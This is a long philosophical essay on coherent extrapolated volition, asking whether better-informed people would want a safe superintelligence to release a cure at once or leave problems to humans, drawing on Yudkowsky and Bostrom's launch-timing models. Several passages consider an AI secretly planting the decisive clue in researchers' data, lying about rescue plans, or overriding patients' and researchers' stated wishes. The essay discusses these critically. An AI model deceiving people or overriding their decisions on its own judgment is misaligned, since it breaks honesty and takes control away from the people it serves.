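# Would better-informed and more reflective people want a superintelligence to hold back or to help quickly?

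## What it means to ask what people would wish if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task, should do once someone has built a safe one. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He suggested that the AI should act on the wishes people would have if they knew more and had reflected longer, wherever those wishes agree. Idealization is the imagined improvement of people's knowledge, reasoning or character before anyone consults their wishes.

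Suppose the superintelligence has worked out a cure for a slow and painful disease, and its makers have told it to do what people would want on reflection. It could offer rapid help by releasing the cure tonight, or it could show restraint by saying nothing and leaving the discovery to human researchers, who are perhaps ten years away, even though it could safely deal with the disease itself.

It seems easy to say that a superintelligence should help quickly with a single disease, and even a person who dislikes too much help may agree. *Free to Optimize*, an essay on how a very powerful AI could help people without running their lives, contains a dialogue in which one speaker objects to an AI that hands him money he would rather have earned. He also says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or the AI found the cure. But the AI could then go on to the next disease,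 and perhaps to poverty, the open problems of mathematics and a person's quarrel with their brother. At some point many people would start wanting to keep a problem for themselves. It is much less clear whether better-informed people would reach that point earlier or later than people do now.

### What Fred wants

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man named Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, since he wanted the diamond and asked for box A only because he guessed wrong. People act on this distinction for each other all the time, mostly without noticing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the example of a friend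 who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they could see the shelf.

A helper who knows where the diamond is and that Fred wants it still has to know how Fred would want to be helped. Yudkowsky lists several options. The helper could tell Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or secretly move the diamond into box A. He could also let Fred make the mistake, so that Fred chooses more carefully next time. The same question arises in curing the disease. Practically everybody wants it gone, but they disagree about who should get rid of it and how.

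The AI could also do the equivalent of secretly moving the diamond, by slipping the decisive clue into a laboratory's data and letting the researchers believe that they had found the cure on their own. *Free to Optimize* replies that people can want to really steer their own lives, and that a convincing illusion of steering does not satisfy that wish. CEV itself contains no rule against such deception. *Position* (2026), which argues that honesty and a few other standards should bind an AI whatever people would wish, points out that an AI following CEV would deceive people if idealized people approved of some benevolent deception.

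Yudkowsky imagines an AI using a detailed model of each person's mind to estimate what that person would want if they gained new knowledge, thought for a year, and grew up for another fifty years. He does not think the estimate has to be perfect. He is wary of ordinary people trying this on each other, because they are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering with others for their own good. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks a friend should leave it there. He would let a superintelligence extrapolate further. But if a patient says "cure me now" and the AI holds back, it overrides the patient's decision for the sake of a wish the patient may not recognise as their own. It does the same to a researcher who says "leave this one to us" if it releases the cure anyway.

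### The four parts of the formula

Yudkowsky defines humankind's coherent extrapolated volition as what it would wish if "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were ...". Each of these four changes could plausibly lead people to want a superintelligence to help quickly or to hold back.

Knowing more is what changes Fred's choice from box A to box B. Most healthy people have at best a vague idea of what the last year of a painful disease is like, or of how many people will go through it during ten years of research. Learning this could turn mild approval of a cure into a much more urgent wish for one. Yudkowsky expects moral growth to bring moments of horror at practices that now seem normal, as slavery once did, and leaving people to die of a curable disease could easily be one of them. But people would also learn how help affects those who receive it. *Free to Optimize*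 mentions parents who help their children so much that the children never become strong, though it allows that this does not happen to every overhelped child. Nobody knows whether a steady supply of cures from a machine would do anything similar to whole societies. If it would, some people who learned this would ask for less help.

The second change, thinking faster, includes thinking better. Yudkowsky's illustration is someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear would do. Applied to the disease, more thought might show that researchers can find satisfying work on another problem, whereas nobody can give the dead their lives back. Making patients wait for a human discovery would then look like the ropes and sticks, a needlessly complicated way to get something available more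 simply. But thinking longer also means following consequences further. Arbital's example is someone who wants revenge on the Capulets and gives it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. In the same way, someone who would want any one cure may, after considering a thousand of them in a row, begin to ask what will be left for people to do.

Being more the people we wished we were is harder to pin down. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he himself thinks is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred faded, as he hopes it will, he would be horrified at the plan. So the killing is not part of his volition, although it is his decision. Whether this condition favors quick relief or restraint depends on what sort of people we wish we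 were. Those who wish they were kinder would presumably want the cure released sooner, while those who wish they were braver or more capable might want more left for people to do. Yudkowsky's own list of what he values in humanity includes both compassion and self-reliance.

People on either side may also have motives they would be embarrassed to discover. A scientist who wants the discovery left to human beings for the sake of human dignity may turn out to want a prize. A donor who demands immediate relief may mostly want to stop seeing distressing pictures. Yudkowsky addresses such cases by having the AI ask whether a person would want a given desire to count as part of their volition before it works out what that volition is. The scientist might ask it to leave out the desire for a prize, but that would not settle whether dignity alone is a good enough reason to wait.

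Yudkowsky includes the last part, growing up farther together, because people do not form their wishes alone in what he calls a padded cell. They argue, imitate and look after one another, and he wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer. Healthy people who had spent years with the sick might well become impatient with any delay. But living together also leads people to care about what they have built jointly, which could include a long tradition of medical research. I think it is too simple to assume that people would want quick relief out of kindness and restraint only out of pride.

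Later statements of CEV do not all keep the four parts. Arbital lists three improvements (more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge together with some self-control) and omits growing up together. The versions still share enough to define a person's extrapolated volition as what that person would want if they had more knowledge, had weighed more arguments and understood themselves better. The differences matter in some cases, because a version that omits growing up together also omits any effect that living among the sick or working alongside others would have had on people's wishes.

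### Coherence, spread, muddle and distance

So far this section has considered one person at a time. A superintelligence would have to deal with billions of people, whose improved wishes might conflict or be impossible to predict. Yudkowsky introduces four terms to describe how this can go well or badly. He calls three of them, spread, muddle and distance, ad hoc and expects better concepts to replace them, but they are still useful for stating the problem.

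Coherence is strong agreement among many extrapolated wishes, without strong opposition. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, while no such agreement exists about pizza toppings. Yudkowsky says that a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. If most people mildly liked the idea of human researchers finding the cure, but the minority who have the disease desperately wanted it gone, the minority could prevail. The outcome could be different if the attachment to human discovery turned out to be the strong and settled wish.

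Spread is the degree to which an extrapolated wish is unpredictable because several outcomes remain likely. For example, you may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things no one can predict. Similarly, a young chemist's eventual view on whether an AI should answer the question she has devoted her career to might depend on which of two teachers she happens to meet. Idealization does not always reduce spread, because a person who cannot decide what kind of person to become carries that uncertainty into hundreds of later choices.

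Muddle means that a person's wishes contradict each other. In Yudkowsky's example, you would not want the banana if you got it, but you would complain indignantly if you didn't. Someone has a muddled wish about the cure if they would resent the AI equally for taking over medicine and for standing by.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred needs one fact to agree that he wants box B, so the distance is short. His change of heart about Steve is at medium distance, because it would become obvious to him only after long education and argument. At long distance, the present person cannot understand the wish at all. A patient who has never heard that a cure exists will want it as soon as someone mentions it. Explaining to the same patient that they would, on reflection, prefer ten more years of human research would take much longer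 and might fail. The wish for restraint may still be right, since many true things are hard to explain, but the claim is harder to check. Yudkowsky would have the AI be more careful about acting on distant wishes than about heeding warnings drawn from them.

### Three reasons for leaving the disease alone

Suppose the disease is still there tomorrow morning. Three quite different things could explain this, and people call all of them "restraint."

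The AI may have held back because people would, on reflection, want to solve the problem themselves. This is restraint in the strict sense, and it is meant to protect human agency, people's ability to shape their own lives. *Free to Optimize* describes the danger as help so strong that good outcomes no longer depend on a person's own choices. Yudkowsky refers to the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their liberty. The robots already work very well, and making them more reliable would only make things worse.

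Help from AI may also come later because of slower development, which is delay in building or launching advanced AI, usually for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, argues for slower development so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He is not asking to save cures for human researchers, since he hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years and recalls that his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about the dangers of superintelligence, calls for a halt to development now but still recommends CEV for later, once people are able to aim a superintelligence.

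A safe AI might also do nothing because people's improved wishes disagree. Arbital would have it act where those wishes agree, such as on not being turned into paperclips, and leave alone matters where they differ, such as pizza toppings. The AI could therefore hold back without anyone having wished it to. If half of humanity wanted the cure tonight and half wanted to wait, with equal conviction, patients would go without it although no one had judged that they should. Yudkowsky accepts that the attempt to find out what humanity wants may turn up nothing coherent. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats CEV as a forerunner of its own approach to AI that supports human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

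These can be told apart by what would end the waiting. Proof that the AI was safe would remove the main reason for slower development but would not affect the argument from agency. Agreement among people's improved wishes would end the deadlock, though the agreement might be to release the cure or to leave it to the researchers. So a person who tells a pollster that AI should go slowly in medicine has not yet given a view on restraint in the strict sense, because they may just be afraid of accidents.

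If we assume the AI is safe, idealization could affect people's wishes in four ways. It may move them towards help, because informed people would understand what suffering is like and the harm delay does. It may move them towards restraint, if reflection shows people how much of a good life consists in doing things oneself. It may move them towards help on some problems and restraint on others, which is close to Yudkowsky's guess that people would want emergency first aid for their civilization but would not want the AI to do humanity's work. Or it may have no fixed direction, in which case whether the AI would provide the cure would depend on where people's reflection happened to start and which arguments and experiences they encountered first.

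## The case that fuller knowledge of suffering calls for rapid help

About 170,000 people die every day, roughly two every second. Most adults could guess that the number is large, and most would call it sad if they heard it, but few would change their plans for the evening. Someone who expects better-informed people to want rapid help can start from this gap between what happens and what anyone takes in. The reasoning then has four steps:

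1. People register only a small part of the world's suffering.
2. Idealization removes that ignorance.
3. As people learn how much suffering there is, their concern grows towards its true scale.
4. Delay then looks as costly to them as it is, so they want a safe superintelligence to help quickly.

In the earlier example, the AI could cure a slow and painful disease tonight, and human researchers could cure it in ten years. A healthy person may know only one patient, visit twice and leave when the patient gets tired. They don't see the nights or the other patients, so ten years of research sounds fairly quick to them. But ten years is about 3,650 nights for each patient who lives that long, and a person who understood what one of those nights is like would presumably find it hard to call the wait short.

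### From knowing to caring

The third step, that the idealized person responds to what they learn with more concern, is a separate premise, though it can seem to follow from the second. Knowing about suffering does not guarantee caring more about it. A torturer knows a good deal about pain and inflicts it anyway. A doctor in a crowded emergency ward may know more about pain than almost anyone, and may get through the day by feeling less. Someone who learned the full scale of suffering might go numb, or might decide that the world is simply like that and go back to their own life.

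Still, someone could reasonably find the premise plausible. In experiments, people's concern tends to grow far less than the number of people affected, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. Very few people would defend this as their considered view. A donor who pays to save one child but not the thousandth has usually run out of money or feeling, or never pictured the thousandth child, rather than concluded that this child matters less. If limits like these keep concern low, an idealization that removes them should raise it.

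Yudkowsky's formula also covers what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and few people wish they cared less about the sick. The premise hardly needs defending for the patients, since they already know what the disease is like, and an AI that consulted everyone would consult them too.

But a supporter of the argument cannot make the premise true by definition. If "idealized" means "more compassionate", then idealized people will want the cure sooner, but we will have learned nothing about how knowledge changes what people want. Someone else could define idealization as becoming braver and more independent, and conclude just as easily that idealized people would want restraint. So the premise has to be a claim about how people would respond if they knew more, and it could turn out to be false, or true of only some people.

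Even people who come to care much more about suffering will want other things besides relieving it. The argument gives them a stronger reason to hurry, but how strong depends on how much suffering delay would allow, which can at least be estimated.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

The fullest quantitative account of the harm from delay is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a working paper by a philosopher better known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could have risky surgery. Without surgery, the patient will probably be fine on any given day, but the small risks add up. Surgery might kill the patient, but if it works it brings many more years in better health. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison, because a person who refuses to play goes home unharmed, whereas if people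 refuse to build superintelligence, 170,000 of them will go on dying each day of disease, ageing and other causes.

In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. People who faced that risk every year and never aged would live for about 1,400 years on average. Launching also carries some probability x of killing everybody at once. It therefore raises life expectancy if

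(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as x is below about 97%.

In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, Bostrom writes that the 97% figure means only that, on these assumptions, average life expectancy goes up at any risk below that level. He says he does not mean that a 97% risk would be acceptable. The model leaves out how the years are shared among people, and it gives a person's thousandth year the same value as their fiftieth.

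The general version also allows for life getting better or worse. Launching immediately raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here x is again the probability that the launch kills everyone. A person's yearly risk of death is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If the yearly risk of death stays constant at m, the average remaining life is 1/m years, so a person who never sees a launch can expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years. With a launch, they have a 1 − x chance of surviving it and can then expect q₁/m₁, which averages to (1 − x)q₁/m₁. The formula gives the values of x for which this average is larger than q₀/m₀. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and equal quality before and after, the threshold is 97.1%.

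Many readers will doubt the 1,400 years. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard even for it, people have 60 years left instead of 40. Then m₁ is 1/60, m₁/m₀ is two thirds, and the threshold falls to one third. The case for launching at high risk therefore depends mostly on the assumption that a superintelligence could more or less abolish ageing.

Suffering enters the formula only through the quality weights, which matter more when people gain fewer years. If people gain 1,360 years, making life twice as good raises the threshold only from 97.1% to 98.6%, and making it ten times as good raises it to 99.7%. If they gain just 20 years, the same improvements raise it from 33.3% to 66.7% and 93.3%. So when superintelligence does little about ageing, the threshold depends mostly on how much misery it relieves.

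Fuller knowledge of suffering would change this calculation. A comfortable person who has only a vague idea of chronic pain or extreme poverty will probably set q₀ too high, and so underestimate what people gain from quick relief. But Bostrom assumes that both weights are positive, which excludes lives so painful that each further year makes things worse for the person living them. Some of the suffering an idealized person would learn about may well be of that kind. The model also leaves out animals, although Bostrom mentions their suffering when he describes the world without superintelligence.

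### How long it is worth waiting

People could also wait a few years and launch once the AI is safer. In the next version of the model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction every year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The table shows a selection of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 95% |
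|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years in the top right cell as well. A commenter noticed that the formula in his appendix gives about 31.4.)

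In one of these cells, the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so the first year of waiting lowers it by about two percentage points. But about one person in forty dies during that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is an average loss of about two points across everyone. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the best wait is only eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, the first year removes about five points, so the best wait is much longer. At this rate of progress, people should launch once the risk is down to about 19%, wherever it started.

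Both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch, because very fast research soon finishes most of the safety work, and with very slow research people die during a wait that adds almost no safety. Long waits make sense mainly when the starting risk is high and research makes steady but not fast progress.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the distant centuries count for little. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice then changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after launch is also twice as good as life now, it changes back to launching at once. People who dislike gambling with their lives should wait somewhat longer. Once developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet released it, researchers can study the system itself, so Bostrom expects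 safety to improve quickly for a year or so. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point fast and then pause for a few months or a few years.

### If the AI is already safe

In Bostrom's models, the only reason to wait is to make the AI less dangerous. If the AI is already safe, the best waiting time is therefore zero at any rate of safety progress. In his appendix, a one-year delay in this case shortens the average person's expected life by about 34 years. One person in forty dies during that year and loses the 1,400 years that a launch would have given them. That averages 35 years per person, minus the one year that people live while they wait.

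Removing the risk also removes a conflict between groups of people. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and cannot wait as long. He adds that caring about one's family does not clearly favour an earlier or a later launch. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. If a launch cannot kill anyone, though, the grandchildren have nothing to gain from waiting either, and caring more about any of these people becomes a reason to hurry. This helps the argument from suffering a good deal, because that argument depends on growing concern making people want faster help.

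Bostrom also describes one way a pause could become permanent. The people who influence the launch date may always be ones who can wait, because they are neither very old nor very sick. When the date arrives they think "not today", and by the next date a new group with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them. Idealization might correct this, since the people deciding how long others should wait would be among those who know least about what waiting is like.

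The 1,400 years are much harder to apply here. Bostrom asks when to launch a superintelligence, while restraint is something an AI might practise after launch. Once launched, an AI could stop a pandemic or prevent a war and still leave this disease to the researchers. Bostrom does not distinguish in his models between a cure that a machine finds and one that people find.

Bostrom also compares launching now with never launching, or with a world in which people keep dying at today's rate until the launch. But the researchers in the example are only ten years from a cure, so leaving it to them would mean ten more years of one disease. Bostrom accepts that such progress would matter, and he imagines people becoming confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years to launch would then lead to no more deaths than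 waiting less than ten years does now. One commenter objected that Bostrom works out how such a breakthrough would change the timetable but never estimates how likely it is. The objection matters even more to whether a superintelligence should hold back, because the harm from leaving problems to people depends largely on how soon they would solve them.

What is good for people is also distinct from what they would want. Bostrom models what is good for them, and in a footnote he lists reasons why their stated preferences may differ from it. They may have false beliefs about how risky the AI is or how good life would be afterwards. They may misunderstand their own interests, or say what sounds respectable. They may also love a grandchild, or care about generations not yet born. Idealization would correct the false beliefs and misunderstandings, and would presumably set aside answers given only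 because they sound respectable. But there is no reason to think it would remove a grandmother's love for her grandchild, which is not a mistake. So a person's extrapolated volition could still differ from what would give that person the most good years, even after the AI had corrected every error.

### What critics say the model leaves out

Bostrom openly adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to this choice in *Full speed ahead!*, accusing Bostrom of framing his argument so that he can disown its reckless conclusion whenever someone challenges it. On LessWrong, a commenter called habryka objects that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

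Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He says that ethics may be complicated and that it can help to work out what one part implies before combining the parts. He also thinks that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than to count all possible future people equally. Even if that is true, habryka could still point out that hardly anyone is indifferent to human extinction. Another commenter tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years.

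That is a serious problem for anyone using the model to decide when to launch a dangerous AI, but a much smaller one for the argument from suffering, because a safe AI does not threaten future generations. They could still be left with less to do if the AI solved every problem before they were born, but we can't measure how bad that would be by counting life-years.

The commenters also disagreed about whether CEV takes a person-affecting view. One suggested that it does, because it consults living people and leaves out the dead, the unborn and animals, except where living people care about them. Another replied that CEV would count what living people want, while Bostrom's model counts only what they experience. For example, a living person may want the forests to survive for another thousand years, and an AI following CEV would have to consider that wish even though the person will not be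 there to see them. The two approaches would agree only if people wanted nothing beyond good experiences for those now alive.

Jan Kulveit made a similar objection on LessWrong that applies even if the AI is safe. He pointed out that ordinary people want things that quality-adjusted life-years do not measure, such as happy lives for their children or living in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed, but thought an AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better and perhaps by improving their minds. He also noted that most people already do not understand the devices and institutions they depend on. This is a fair answer, but it does not help people who want to have worked out for themselves how the world works.

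Some people also don't want a much longer life, even a safe one. One commenter observed that societies give extreme longevity almost no priority and tend to regard the wish for it as a neurosis of the very rich. Another noted that many people think of Icarus and Frankenstein when they hear about such plans. Bostrom discusses a milder view, that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, so more years add little. He suspects that people who hold this view are picturing old age as it is now, with its pain, loneliness and failing abilities. They might feel differently if they pictured an extra century in good health among friends who were also still alive. This is in effect an argument about idealization, because Bostrom expects people to want more life once they correct a false picture of it.

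He supports it with a 1998 study by Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues, who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf had expected them to give up more. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

These answers are good evidence that outsiders misjudge what illness is like for the people who have it, as the argument from suffering assumes. But the outsiders overestimated how much life the patients would trade for better health. If healthy people learned what these patients knew, they might become more anxious to prevent deaths and somewhat less anxious about poor health. That might still favour a quick cure for a fatal disease, but it would give less support to the claim that fuller knowledge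 makes all suffering look worse than people had supposed.

Häggström also worries about anyone who claims to know what people would want on reflection. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. A supporter of Bostrom's model could reply that such people are confused about their true preferences, but Häggström calls this paternalism. He rejects paternalism that offers people long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone, though he does not reject all paternalism. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

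Kulveit had also complained that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a social planner and ignores the patient's preferences. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from somebody else working out the trade-offs. That is a reasonable defence of a working paper, but it does not do much to defend CEV, because an AI following CEV may act without waiting for the patient's decision.

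Häggström's example is much weaker if the AI is safe, because the person he imagines is mainly refusing the risk. A safe AI could offer the cure and let patients accept or decline it, without anyone telling them what they really wanted. An AI that withheld the cure from patients who had asked for it would then be more open to the charge of paternalism than one that offered it. The researchers, however, cannot decline the cure in the same way, because once it exists they have nothing left to discover.

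## The case that reflection on agency and meaning calls for restraint

Suppose the AI releases the cure tonight, and the researchers come to work in the morning. They are happy for the patients. Some of them have spent twenty years on this disease, so they choose another one to study, and the AI cures that one a few days later. After a few weeks they realize that the AI will solve any problem they work on before they make much progress, and that it would do so just as soon if they did no work at all.

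Someone who expects better-informed people to want restraint can start from what these researchers have lost. People want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. If a helper solves every problem, people's choices no longer affect what happens to them, even if everything that happens is good. Some wishes, like Fred's wish for box A, disappear when people learn more, but this one supposedly becomes clearer the longer people think about it. So after enough reflection, they would ask even a superintelligence they trusted completely to leave many problems to them.

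The argument for restraint assumes that people who know more would still want to do things themselves. This is as open to doubt as the argument from suffering's assumption that people who know more would care more. Yudkowsky developed much of the case for restraint in essays from 2008 and 2009, including *Free to Optimize*, a few years after he proposed CEV.

### An AI that tops up your income

Yudkowsky thinks of help as another agent pushing your future in roughly the direction you are already pushing it. A human helper always leaves you something to do, because no human can foresee and use every opportunity you have, but a superintelligence might leave you nothing. He also worries that you may trust such help so much that you stop trying.

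Yudkowsky illustrates the loss of influence with an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. The help seems small, but the AI would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would do nothing. He compares it with an AI that gives you a million dollars whatever you do and then leaves you alone.

| | You work hard | You do nothing |
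|---|---|---|
| The AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The AI gives you $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

With the AI that tops you up, your work makes no difference to how much money you end up with. With the other AI, your work makes a difference of $999,750, even though that AI gave you four thousand times as much. So an AI can help people a great deal and still leave them in charge of their lives, or help them very little and take over.

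One speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue objects that the AI has already gone, so if you stopped working now, you would have only $250. The other replies that a lazier person would have received a bigger gift. They are in effect arguing about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which you choose after a reliable predictor has already acted on its forecast of your choice. Commenters on the essay suggested the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less, and whether the results would have differed about as much as your efforts did.

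A compromise in which the AI gives the researchers ten years to cure the disease, then releases its own cure if they fail, would have trouble meeting this test. The patients would get well in the tenth year anyway, so the researchers' work would matter only if they finished early. For success to depend fully on the researchers, the AI would have to be willing to let them fail, and the patients might then stay ill for another thirty years.

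The AI could also keep its plan secret. Yudkowsky considers a helper who announces that no rescue is coming and then rescues people anyway. He remarks that this did not work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, former heads of the US central bank, but a superintelligence could probably lie better than they could. People who believed it would keep trying, but their choices still wouldn't decide the outcome. Yudkowsky compares this to wanting a love affair with a real person and getting a puppet you mistake for one. Psychologists have since studied the same wish for something real by asking people whether they would enter an "experience machine" that gave them a perfect but illusory life.

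The secret plan is harder to defend if the AI consults the wishes of idealized researchers. The actual researchers may never find out about the plan, but their idealized versions would know about it, because idealization includes knowing more. They might still approve, as people sometimes approve of a surprise party, but the AI could not get their approval by hiding the plan from them.

### The patients' side

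If the researchers' work matters only because patients will stay ill when it fails, the patients suffer for the sake of the researchers' sense of purpose. This is a serious objection, and some defenders of struggle make it harder to answer. *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents suffering as part of how people flourish, warns that removing it may leave them bored, and concludes that there is a duty to preserve the conditions for striving. But the people who suffer are often not the ones who flourish. A patient's pain gives a researcher a good reason to work, but she would presumably prefer to be cured, even if that left him bored.

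*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024), a book about what people would live for if technology had solved every practical problem, imagines aliens who discover Earth and want above all to preserve its human ecosystem in its natural splendour. They especially want to keep the psychopathic killers and the death squads, and would think it a tragedy if healthy people living in peace replaced this rich diversity. Bostrom calls this attitude appallingly callous. *Book review*, a LessWrong post that quotes the passage, describes it as a rant about preserving nature, but the criticism applies equally well to someone who wants to preserve diseases so that researchers have something to cure.

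A commenter on that post, who had some sympathy with the aliens, asked whether they should instead remould humans into whatever form they preferred. Another commenter, who criticised the aliens' attitude, wrote that if they intervened without people's consent, people should treat it as an act of war. Lack of consent is a good reason not to improve people, but it doesn't support the researchers, because the patients have asked for the cure.

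Defenders of restraint have a stronger case if they admit, as Yudkowsky does, that nobody should have to stay ill for the sake of other people's purposes. He imagines someone who has spent twenty years working on a cancer cure, making friends and learning skills along the way, when an alien superintelligence offers the cure for thirty dollars. He thinks that person should take it, because even one patient's suffering outweighs any fun in solving the problem, and he makes the same exception for emergencies generally. He defends the wish to do difficult things when doing them slowly doesn't leave anyone else in pain.

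This is the best reply to the objection, but it leaves a much narrower case for restraint. Most problems that people consider important matter because they hurt somebody. Even a theorem in pure mathematics may help chemists design a drug, so a mathematician who asks the AI to leave it alone may unknowingly be asking strangers to wait for that drug. Restraint is easiest to defend when the people who want to do the work are also the ones harmed by the delay.

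### What difficulty is good for

Yudkowsky uses computer games to explore why people might still want to do difficult things when they no longer have to. Playing a game takes work too, though people imagine that machines will one day do all the work and leave them free to play. Somebody could write a program to get players past the hard parts, and others could improve it until all that was left was a screen that said "YOU WIN" and never changed.

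Yudkowsky concludes that people need some goals that are good to pursue as well as goals that are good to reach. Everyone wants cancer cured and would skip the work if they could. But once it is cured the work is over, so it can't occupy anyone for the next ten thousand years. A runner who wants to win a race wants to do it by running against real opponents, with some chance of losing, so a button that made her win would be useless to her. He acknowledges that even a fair win isn't entirely her own doing, since she didn't design her leg muscles.

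Natural selection gave people minds for solving problems, but Yudkowsky does not think that justifies anything by itself. He cares more about what people, being human, wish they were, and he does not wish to become a happy blob. CEV takes such ideals into account, so he and anyone who shares his ideal would have a reason to keep wishing for difficulty after long thought.

But someone who has spent years trying to become calmer and less ambitious may hope that reflection will free them from the need to achieve things. *Book review* points out that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and considers this a stronger answer to the worry about purpose than most of what Bostrom offers. Such people might want to sit in a garden with their friends and let the AI finish the mathematics, without wanting to be happy blobs.

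### Living next to the Minds

Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* is about the Culture, a fictional society in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Its people are beautiful, healthy and live for about four hundred years, while artificial superintelligences called Minds run the ships and cities. Anyone who wants something asks a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. Yudkowsky complains that nobody in the Culture seems to get smarter with age, and that its people have little use for becoming stronger.

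Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the Minds are there at all. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children are supposed to be the heroes, but Aslan gathers the army and defeats the Witch, and he has no obvious need for the children. Yudkowsky asks his readers whether they wouldn't prefer to have everything the Culture offers, including its health, wealth and freedom, with room to keep growing and no Minds nearby.

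Many readers would probably prefer the world without Minds. Yudkowsky thinks such preferences are good but inconclusive evidence about what the future should be like, because there is nothing else to build it from. But his question keeps health and wealth the same in both worlds, so readers can say yes without giving up either. A patient who chose to wait for human researchers would give up ten years of health. The preference for a world without Minds may be real but too weak to make anyone accept that loss.

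Yudkowsky is also less opposed to powerful machines than he first seems in the essay. He hopes that the first superintelligence will have no experiences at all, partly so that it will not be a rival main character in anyone's story. He would let people gradually grow into something like Minds themselves, and he allows that later generations might have different emotions and not feel overshadowed. A commenter pointed out that if people may grow, somebody will want to grow as fast as possible, and that person could soon make everybody else's efforts superfluous. The commenter thought it would be odd to limit one person's intelligence because others were not ready. An AI that held back the people who wanted to grow fastest would protect some people's agency by restricting that of others.

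In the novels, the people of the Culture justify their comfortable lives by doing good works for less advanced civilizations. Yudkowsky does not think this can last, because the Minds could do the work better and faster, and a life that consists only of rescuing people has no point once nobody needs rescuing. If that is right, leaving diseases uncured would not even give the researchers a lasting purpose, because the researchers would eventually cure them.

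### Changing the rules and leaving

Yudkowsky bases his alternative to the Minds on legal precedent. When he was young, he thought it silly for judges to follow the decisions of earlier judges, who knew less. Later he learned that people can make contracts and plans only if they know what the courts will do. A judge who sought the best outcome in every case might improve many outcomes but make it impossible for anyone to plan.

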